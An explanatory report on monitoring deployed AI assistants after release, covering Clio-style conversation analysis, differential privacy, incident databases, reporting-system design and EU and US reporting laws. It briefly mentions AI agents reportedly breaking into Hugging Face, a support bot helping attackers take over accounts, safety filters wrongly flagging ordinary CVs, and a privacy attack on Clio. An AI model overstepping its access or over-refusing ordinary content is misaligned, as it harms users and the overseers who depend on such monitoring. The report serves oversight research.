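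Jones and colleagues could often recognise a bad answer by a particular word, such as an ingredient of a dangerous chemical. A deployer usually needs a judge to recognise a failure such as a wrong refund promise, and a judge that wrongly flags 3% of good answers would hide a failure probability of 0.1% among its false alarms. The method therefore suits failures that software can verify exactly, such as a confirmed refund with no matching payment.

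Developers can also use the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweights the results to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. With 500 answers to a given question, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer in 500. Most deployers can't use this method because they lack access to the model's internals.

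## What developers, deployers and users can each see

Deployers can't see a model's internals or how it performs in other companies' products. The developer may see traffic from many of those products, but it doesn't know each company's policies or what happened to the customers afterwards.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests from many products, as far as contracts allow | Whether a refund answer was right, and whether the money arrived |
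| Vendor | Conversations from the deployers it serves | Other vendors' products that use the same model |
| Deployer | Its own conversations, policies and payment records | Other deployers' conversations |
| Customer or aid recipient | The answer and the harm it did | Whether the model, the search or an old document caused it |

People who are affected by the assistant but never used it see even less. The daughter who misses a school term because her father got the wrong list of documents may not know that an AI was involved.

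### One failure in twenty shops

Suppose twenty online shops use the same model, each through one of two vendors. After an update, its replies start to include a nonexistent seven-day grace period for late returns. The error appears in four of each shop's 10,000 monthly conversations. A shop that checks 300 random conversations has an 11% chance of seeing at least one case, so about two of the twenty shops find one that month.

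Those two shops will probably look for a local cause. One finds an ambiguous sentence on its returns page and rewrites it, and the other adds "never offer a grace period" to the assistant's instructions. If the repairs work, neither shop has any reason to suspect the model or tell anyone else. The other eighteen shops have seen no sign of the problem, and any of the 80 misinformed customers who complain will complain to their own shop.

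The developer may have received all 80 conversations, including the passages from the returns policies. A model judge could detect that these passages mention no grace period, but only if the developer thought to look for invented grace periods. It would also raise false alarms about shops that do allow a few extra days but state this on a page the search didn't return.

If the shops pooled their checks, they would have 6,000 conversations and a 70% chance of seeing at least two cases. If the same invention appeared at two shops with different documents and different vendors, that would suggest the model was the source. But someone would have to compare the two cases and know that both shops use the same model, and shops that buy from a vendor may not know which model they use.

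### Three kinds of information

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that regulators and the public lack into three kinds. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) turns this classification into a list of data that governments could request.

| Kind of information | Who usually has it | What it would be for the twenty shops |
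|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage: who uses which model, and how much | Companies that run the model | A list of the shops that use the model |
| Application use: what people do with the product | Companies that build or offer the product | The conversations about late returns |
| Impacts and incidents: what happened as a result | Affected people, and anyone who surveys or observes them | The customers whose refunds never came |

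Stein and colleagues mainly argue that these kinds of information are most useful when someone links them. A confirmed failure at one shop helps only that shop, unless someone also has a list of the model's other users and can warn them. They want governments to take the lead because companies have little incentive to share. They also acknowledge that figures on usage by sector could show competitors where to expand, and that a duty to report misuse could tempt companies to detect less of it.

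Some of the proposals have since made progress. The US Census Bureau, whose survey Stein and colleagues cite as a model, still asks businesses about their use of AI. Anthropic began a regular index of how people use Claude at work, and Axios reported in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that it was publishing the data for outside researchers. In 2026 Anthropic also let outsiders use its data to investigate their own questions. When Stein and colleagues wrote, the EU's AI Act already required reports of some serious incidents.

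Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 providers, finds that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. As a result, there is little data on harm to link with the new usage data.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Developers can analyse traffic without having staff read it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this with a tool that uses Claude models to read the conversations.

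Clio first has a model answer a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and uses the numbers to sort the answers into groups. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and short description. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to particular kinds of writing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

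Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

Clio can find patterns that no single customer could see. It revealed a network of accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no conversation broke the rules on its own. It also showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging job applicants' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

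The invented grace period would be much harder to find. If Clio groups conversations by task, right and wrong answers about late returns end up in the same group. The analyst would have to ask a different question, such as whether the assistant promised something the retrieved passages don't support. The 94% figure doesn't apply to questions like this, because the test covered only topics. Anthropic warns in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that it did not validate judgments of the model's behaviour.

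The appendix also warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Claude also tends to exaggerate when labeling problems, so it may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is.

Sampling also misses rare failures. Suppose the developer handles 100 million conversations a month and gives Clio a random million of them. On average, the sample would contain fewer than one of the 80 invented grace periods. If the minimum group size were 50, the model would have to invent about 5,000 a month before the sample contained enough to form a group. Even then, Clio could not show whether anyone had lost money, because it analyses only what people write in the conversation.

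### Outside researchers and formal guarantees

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. The company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only group descriptions and counts. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

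The arrangement made mistakes hard to catch because nobody could compare a group's label with the conversations in it. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

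Clio's privacy also depends on models following instructions to leave things out. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a method from Google Research that offers a mathematical guarantee instead, called differential privacy. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what the method publishes. If x and x′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, M is the method and E is any set of possible results, then

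Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, a result that has a 10% chance of appearing when a customer's conversation is left out of the data has at most a 16.5% chance when it is included. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether the conversation was in the data.

Urania does this by adding random noise when it forms the groups, measures their size and counts keywords. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of around 200. Another model then writes the group's summary from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation. The summary therefore can't reveal a name that isn't on the list, but it also can't report "grace period" if that term is missing.

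*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that the privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, not all of a person's conversations. For a customer with ten conversations, the factor e^ε in the example grows from 1.6 to e⁵, or about 148, which is hardly any protection. The same paper describes a newer method that adds noise to a statistical summary and uses the model only to put the result into words.

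Researchers disagree about whether Clio needs such a guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that its layers of protection could fail together and reveal private details. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack on the real system too difficult to be worthwhile. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Kairouz has a stake in the alternative, Urania, because he worked on it, but the objection is sound. The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published descriptions can't identify users, but much weaker evidence about someone who interferes with the data.

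### What contracts remove from view

The 2024 results and the 2026 pilot both exclude Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, as well as customers who reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, as a shop's AI assistant normally would. The best public data on how people use Claude therefore come from individuals' own accounts and show almost nothing about customer service or aid chatbots.

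Anthropic sees somewhat more than it publishes. For safety investigations, it also runs Clio on some of the traffic from its programming interface, and only authorised staff see the results. Anthropic uses these investigations to look for misuse, such as spam networks, not for errors such as wrong refund promises. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that its aggregate analysis never examines a particular customer's behaviour. That may reassure a shop, but it also means the analysis won't warn the shop if its assistant is failing.

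Some customers go further and sign a no-retention agreement, under which the developer processes their requests but doesn't store the text afterwards. Tamkin and colleagues exclude certain organisations with such agreements even from safety investigations. If eight of the twenty shops had one, the developer could search for at most 48 of the 80 invented grace periods. It also couldn't later compare those eight shops' answers from before and after the update. It could in principle count certain failures while processing requests and keep only the totals, if the contract allowed this and the developer knew in advance what to count.

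Banks, hospitals and aid organisations have the strongest reasons to sign such agreements, so developers probably see least where a wrong answer can do the most harm. The deployer can still keep its own log, which is then the only record. If a deployer runs an open model on its own computers, the developer sees none of that use.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of that fall may come from changes to the scoring, because 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine stayed the same. Developers were also less willing to take part, as 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

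Developers disclosed an average of 25% of the usage information the index covers, and six of the 13, including Google and Meta, disclosed none. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. The average for impact was 29%, but this category mostly covers which products and customers use a model, not whom it has harmed.

Post-deployment monitoring scored higher, at 43%, but its items cover things such as rewards for finding security flaws, rules for reporting incidents and ways to submit feedback. A developer could therefore score 100% without counting any of its model's wrong answers.

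Writer (100%) and IBM (80%), which sell mainly to businesses, scored highest on usage. Both say they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. The index gives credit to a developer that admits it lacks a piece of information and names who has it, so a high score can partly reflect these admissions. They are useful because regulators then know to ask the deployers instead.

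Partnership on AI also finds that providers collect feedback on security risks more readily than on broader safety concerns. A researcher who finds a way to steal data may therefore have a clearer place to report it than a shop that finds the model has invented a grace period.

### The case against wider monitoring

People tell assistants about debts, illnesses and violent partners, often because they believe nobody else will know. They also write about relatives and colleagues, who have not consented. If users learn that a developer, regulator or researcher may analyse what they write, some will stop asking. If a woman stops asking how to leave a violent husband, she loses that help, and the monitoring system records only a drop in conversations about violence.

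The purpose of monitoring can also change after the tools are built. Software that finds invented refund rules in millions of chats can just as easily find people planning a protest. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. They compare it with the heavily criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones. Clio already has two settings. For research it hides small groups, but for safety investigations Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. Only Anthropic's own rules and contracts determine which setting it uses, and a new government or owner could change them.

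Even fully anonymous results can do harm. If an analysis shows that many speakers of one language are asking about a particular border crossing, the police can send patrols there without identifying anyone. Anthropic's definition of a privacy breach covers small identifiable groups but not patterns among large anonymous ones. Anthropic wants researchers to consider those patterns when they design a study, so refugees' safety depends on the judgment of whoever approves it. Aid recipients may also feel unable to refuse to be included.

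These are strong reasons not to give more people access to conversations, but they don't justify all the secrecy that the transparency index found. Publishing the number of users, the industries that use a model and the number of confirmed failures would reveal nothing about any individual, so a company that withholds this information is mostly protecting its business. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition also discourages developers from publishing usage data.

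### What privacy protection costs in detail

Aggregation, as in Clio and Urania, covers a very large number of conversations but loses the details needed to diagnose a failure. A group called "questions about late returns" doesn't show which answers were wrong, which passages the model had received or which customers need a correction. Raising the minimum group size loses more detail, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial College team linked one group to a popular open-source project.

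Opt-in samples let analysts read the whole conversation, check a judge's verdict and see where the error began. But if 5% of customers agree to share their chats, the sample will contain only about four of the 80 invented grace periods. It may contain an even smaller share of the most sensitive failures, because people may avoid certain subjects when they know others will read the conversation. Stein and colleagues list this bias as a drawback of consented chat logs, and the trouble with WildChat shows how misleading an unrepresentative collection can be.

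A trusted intermediary could combine information from companies that don't want to share it with one another. Stein and Dunlop point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes the results. Anthropic's pilot used a weaker version of this idea. The outside teams chose the questions, but Anthropic kept the data and reviewed every group description before passing it on. The partnerships began in February 2026 and the first findings came out in August, which is fast enough for research on how people work with AI but much too slow to stop a wrong refund promise.

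Each of the twenty shops could start by sending an intermediary the model's name and version, the date and a one-sentence description of the failure, such as "invents a grace period for late returns", without sharing any conversations. Two such reports would be enough for the intermediary to warn the other eighteen shops. To find the cause, it would need the retrieved passages and perhaps the shops' instructions, which some shops would refuse to share. It would also learn only about failures that a shop had already confirmed, which in this example is about two of the 80.

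## How incident reporting systems work

When an intermediary collects failure reports from some shops and warns the others, it is running a small incident reporting system. Aviation and medicine have relied on larger ones for decades, and several organisations now collect reports of AI incidents. Most of these AI reports come from the news, so they rarely contain what another deployer needs to know.

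### What a useful report contains

Suppose an aid organisation's chatbot told a man he had 30 days to appeal against the rejection of his asylum claim, when he had only seven. Other organisations that read only the headline "Chatbot gives refugee wrong deadline" would learn that such errors happen, but not whether their own chatbots make them. The sample report below describes this imaginary case in enough detail for them to check.

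| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Legal information chatbot on WhatsApp, run by an aid organisation on a vendor's software |
| Version | Model A, version of 15 September 2026; instructions no. 14; help articles as of 28 October |
| Conversation | 3 November, in Dari. The user wrote that the authorities had rejected his claim on 30 October under the accelerated procedure, and asked how long he had to appeal. The chatbot answered 30 days. The search had returned the page on the ordinary procedure |
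| Correct answer | Seven days, checked by a lawyer against the current law |
| Harm | The user missed the deadline on 6 November. A lawyer has asked the court to accept a late appeal |
| Suspected cause | The search. With the right page, the chatbot gave the right deadline in 10 of 10 replays |
| Others affected | 23 people who asked about the accelerated procedure and got the same page |
| Correction | 12 November: staff took over all questions about appeals. 13 November: staff reached 19 of the 23 people, 11 of whom still had time to appeal |

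The replays suggest that the vendor's other customers should check their own pages on appeals, even if they use a different model. If the chatbot had still answered 30 days when given the right page, every organisation using Model A would have had reason to check. The cause remains "suspected" because ten replays of one question can't rule out that the model contributed.

The person involved, the organisation and the vendor each know only part of what happened, so none of them could complete an incident report alone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) therefore suggests reporting severe incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later.

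The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. The OECD selected them from 88 candidates and made seven mandatory. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models went further and asked developers for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public incident databases mostly hold high-level information, which helps researchers spot trends but rarely lets them identify a cause.

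The date, language and procedure could identify the man even without his name, so the copy sent to other organisations might give only the month.

### Where the public collections get their entries

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles, which human editors review. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents by spring 2026. Just 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, and most of those who corresponded with the database submitted articles they happened to read. The incident numbering had reached at least 1697 by September (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*).

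The OECD collects its entries automatically. Its software gathers news articles about the same event, and a language model classifies the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident has led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. If a lawyer had corrected the man's deadline in time, the AI Incident Database could have listed the case as an incident, but the OECD would probably have called it a hazard.

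The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,991 incidents and hazards at the end of September 2026, up from 14,530 in the spring. The hazards include a forecast that AI could force 11 million Americans to change occupations and a bank's warning that a Meta shopping assistant could hurt Apple's revenue. The software can list one event several times because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

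The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker doesn't collect its own reports, so adding its total to the database's would count the same incidents twice.

The severity ratings are also uncertain. In a pilot that the MIT AI Risk Initiative described in June 2026, two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings. The initiative suggests that incomplete reports are one likely reason. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually matched the agreement between the two experts on all five classification schemes, but the team had revised the model's instructions using the same ten incidents, so it may do worse on new ones.

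### Why the counts can't give a failure rate

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Incident databases count reported incidents but don't measure how much AI is used. Booth (2026) reported that AI incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but the use of AI was also growing quickly, so the rise alone doesn't show whether each use became more or less dangerous.

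Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities for conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The estimated share of conversations with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%, while matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

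Database entries rose about sixfold, while the number of conversations tripled and the harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. The formula therefore implies that the number of entries per bad reply rose about 3.6-fold (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). Someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's results for especially challenging conversations to all relevant conversations and all companies' chatbots. The true shares could be much lower than 60% and 33%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate only about a 59% probability that use rose without an increase in harm per use.

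The share of harms recorded can change a lot without anyone noticing. Before a case enters a database, someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If half of the remaining cases pass each of these six steps, 1.6% end up in the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, and the count triples although people suffer no more harm.

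The case of the man with the wrong deadline could drop out of the reporting process at almost any step. He may blame himself for misreading the answer, and a journalist may never hear about him. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every report came through a third party, such as a journalist or regulator, rather than from a child. Refugees' own accounts are likely to be missing too.

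News coverage can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI inflates the count, but that journalists report fewer individual failures as AI becomes routine. Database editors' decisions also affect the count. The AI Incident Database added 109 incident IDs from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the later ones concern Kosovo because, as Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup*, the editor had searched for older local stories. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

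A deployer can calculate a failure rate because it knows how many conversations its assistant had. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls partnerships with deployers the most direct way to obtain the missing denominators. Public collections are more useful for finding test cases than for calculating rates, but they can be hard to search. None of Atherton's ten groups covers customer service, for example, so a case in which Meta's support bot reportedly helped attackers take over Instagram accounts appears under agents and cybersecurity.

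### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They described each system by seven choices. The right-hand column shows one possible design for aid chatbots.

| Choice | Options | For aid chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
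| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Aid workers and users report to a body that neither funds nor regulates the organisations |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, except for severe harm |
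| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warnings to other organisations |

Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report their mistakes honestly to someone who can fine them. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore has the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines, run its best-known voluntary system. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Aid organisations may fear a donor as much as a regulator, so their reporting system should not be run by donors either.

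The same model failed on the railways, where NASA also administers a confidential system for reporting near misses. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely and already withhold technical information, would cooperate as airlines do. AI errors can also be harder to notice than near misses, which pilots usually recognise. For example, a refugee who gets a wrong but plausible deadline from an AI product has no reason to report it.

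Mandatory reporting mostly covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. It can change behaviour as well as collect information. Wei and Heim cite a study in which American states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general had 10.1% fewer complaints of identity theft on average. But companies exploit vague or narrow rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

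AI incident reporting rules can have similar gaps. California officials said a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A threshold for chatbots could name specific outcomes, such as a missed legal deadline or an unauthorised payment, which would leave less room for argument than "serious harm".

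Voluntary channels are better suited to near misses, which are far more common than incidents that cause major harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. The cases of the 11 people who still had time to appeal are near misses that reveal the same faulty search as the man's case. An organisation that looked for such cases before anyone missed a deadline could prevent the harm entirely. Wei and Heim report a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

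Anonymity benefits individuals most, because an employee may fear losing their job for reporting an incident. When the law requires a company to report, the recipient usually knows which company it is. For chatbot incidents, confidential reports have an advantage over anonymous ones because an investigator can go back to the reporter and ask for the chat log.

A single reporting channel rarely reaches everyone who has relevant information. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources. When a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, the equivalent would be to ask legal aid lawyers, who see missed appeals but may not know that a chatbot caused them.

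### When there are more reports than staff can handle

If more people can report incidents, somebody has to decide which reports to investigate first. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates this decision. In the simulation, an authority receives a monthly average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. It can handle about half of the resulting work.

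Each report has a cost, a potential damage d, and an accessibility a, which measures from 0 to 1 how easily people encounter the problem. Its priority score is ln(1 + a × d). For example, a user's report with a = 0.7 and d = 150 scores about 4.7, and an expert's report with a = 0.3 and d = 1,500 scores about 6.1.

The researchers ran 15 simulated months 100 times for each of four policies. The units of damage and cost are arbitrary.

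| Policy | Reports processed first | Average potential damage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The earliest | 181 | 8.60 |
| Random | Any | 205 | 8.17 |
| Priority | Those with the highest scores | 559 | 11.18 |
| Diversity | High scores, spread across types of risk | 458 | 9.67 |

The priority policy handles reports of the most damaging incidents, but these cost more to process, so the same budget covers about a quarter fewer reports than first come, first served. The diversity policy gives up some of the priority policy's gain to cover more types of risk. Both process a larger share of expert reports than the two simpler policies.

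Cebrian and colleagues then model how people react to the authority's treatment of them. A group's incentive to report grows if the authority processes a larger share of its reports than expected, and shrinks otherwise. Suppose users expect the authority to process half of their reports, but it processes only 30%, which reduces their incentive by 2% a month. After a year, their incentive would be 22% lower. If reporting fell in proportion, 25 monthly reports would become about 20, and the authority could mistake the decline for an improvement.

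In the simulation, the priority-led policies led experts to report more and discouraged users and public testers from reporting. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but problems with user experience and content moderation returned. First-come, first-served processing does not depend on who sent a report, so under the simulation's rule a growing backlog should discourage all groups about equally. This would preserve the mix of reports, but dangerous ones would have to wait their turn.

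These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simulation, experts never report misinformation, privacy problems or bias, and ordinary users never report security problems. The wrong appeal deadline would count as misinformation, so no simulated expert would report it, although a refugee lawyer might well notice it in practice. Cebrian and colleagues also applied the policies to 152,296 conversations from WildChat that software had marked as toxic. They calculated both damage and cost from toxicity scores, and a polite answer with the wrong deadline would score close to zero. The conversations also can't show whether real users stop reporting when an authority ignores them.

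The mechanism is still plausible, and an authority can guard against it with little effort. It could choose a fifth of its cases at random and tell every reporter what happened to their report. It could also divide each report's score by the amount of work the report requires. In the simulation, an ordinary user's report typically requires 4.5 units of work and an expert's about 20, so the user's report in the example above would come first.

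### Reporting a flaw before it does harm

Wei and Heim distinguish flaws, which are conditions of a system, from incidents, which are events. A tester can find a flaw before any user encounters it. For example, a chatbot's tendency to confuse two appeal procedures is a flaw. An incident occurs when the chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline as a result, even if a lawyer corrects it in time.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled partly on how security researchers report software bugs. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Companies would accept reports on many kinds of flaws and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. A shared service would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

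A good flaw report lets the recipient reproduce the defect. For the appeal procedures, it would include the question in Dari, the passage the model received, the exact model version and how often the model failed, say 12 times in 200 attempts. Without the failure rate, a developer who tried the question only a few times might see no failure and close the report as not reproducible.

The developer alone may not be able to fix the problem. Wei and Heim point out that companies can often patch security holes, whereas safety problems may be harder to fix in the model itself. This is a strong reason to alert every deployer of an affected model, because each can protect its own users in the meantime. An aid organisation could have staff answer questions about appeals, while a shop that uses the model only to answer questions about parcels could ignore the alert.

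A model's developer usually doesn't know everyone who deploys it, so vendors have to pass alerts on. Organisations that run an open model on their own computers would need a public notice. Publishing details of a security flaw can help attackers, which justifies giving deployers time to protect themselves first. That reason for delay doesn't apply to a model that confuses two appeal procedures, which can cause harm without being attacked.

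### New sharing schemes in 2026

Most reporting schemes governments discussed in autumn 2026 concern the developers of the most capable models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an American plan for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, alongside voluntary practices from three agencies. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

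On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses. The pilot would start with common categories and a secure way to report, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said experts would hold talks, but nobody has set a timetable. The pilot is meant to supplement safety information that comes mostly from leading developers, so it could in principle cover errors such as a wrong deadline or a mistaken refund promise.

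Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent reporting. Such reporting would also help deployers that run an open model themselves, because the model's developer can't report failures in those deployments.

Schemes for a single sector could use more specific categories. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends adding AI incidents to India's existing telecoms rules, because general databases have inconsistent categories and little focus on any one industry. A telecoms regulator could ask about customer service chats that invented contract terms or gave customers no way to reach a human. In the aid sector, the SAFE AI framework published in 2026 already asks each organisation to list its incidents on a public Transparency Card. If someone collected the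 cards and sorted them by model and vendor, one organisation's entry could alert the others to a problem.

### Liability, volume and paperwork

A company that reports that its assistant gave someone the wrong deadline comes close to admitting fault. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly cite fear of liability as a reason not to report. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave them without the logs they need to find the cause of an incident.

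The law can protect the report without protecting the facts in it. The man who missed his deadline should still be able to get the conversation and the passage the chatbot used, because he may need them to persuade a court to accept a late appeal. If the law protected the facts too, AI companies could use a reporting scheme to hide defects from the public, as manufacturers have done with confidential settlements and court orders.

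An open channel could also fill with trivial complaints, though much of the volume would be repeated reports of the same failures. The wrong deadline affected 24 people but needs only one report, because the same search error misled them all. The system could request one report per failure mode, with an estimate of how many people it affected, and require separate reports only for severe harm. Language models could group similar reports, provided that staff also read a random sample of those the models set aside.

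Paperwork grows when every authority designs its own form. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A small charity could not cope with anything similar, and time spent on forms takes its staff away from answering refugees. A common form that the charity fills in once and several recipients accept would remove much of this work. If the form takes 30 minutes per failure mode and the charity finds four in a month, reporting takes two hours, much less time than finding the failures.

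## Legal duties to monitor and report

Laws that require monitoring and incident reports mostly apply to the makers of AI systems that lawmakers class as high-risk and to the developers of the most capable models. An airline's refund assistant or an aid group's asylum information assistant is usually neither, so an aid group that tells others its assistant gave a wrong appeal deadline usually does so by choice. If any law covers these assistants' failures, it is an older one on consumer protection, personal data or negligence.

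| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incident | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
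| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | New office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | Any organisation responsible for personal data | Data breach that puts people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | May 2018 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the "provider" of a system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The provider of a ready-made assistant is usually the vendor. An aid organisation that builds its own chatbot on a general-purpose model is both provider and deployer, even if the chatbot is free.

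Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, including data from deployers. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced the mandatory template with guidance and a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit the plan to their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare monitoring across providers.

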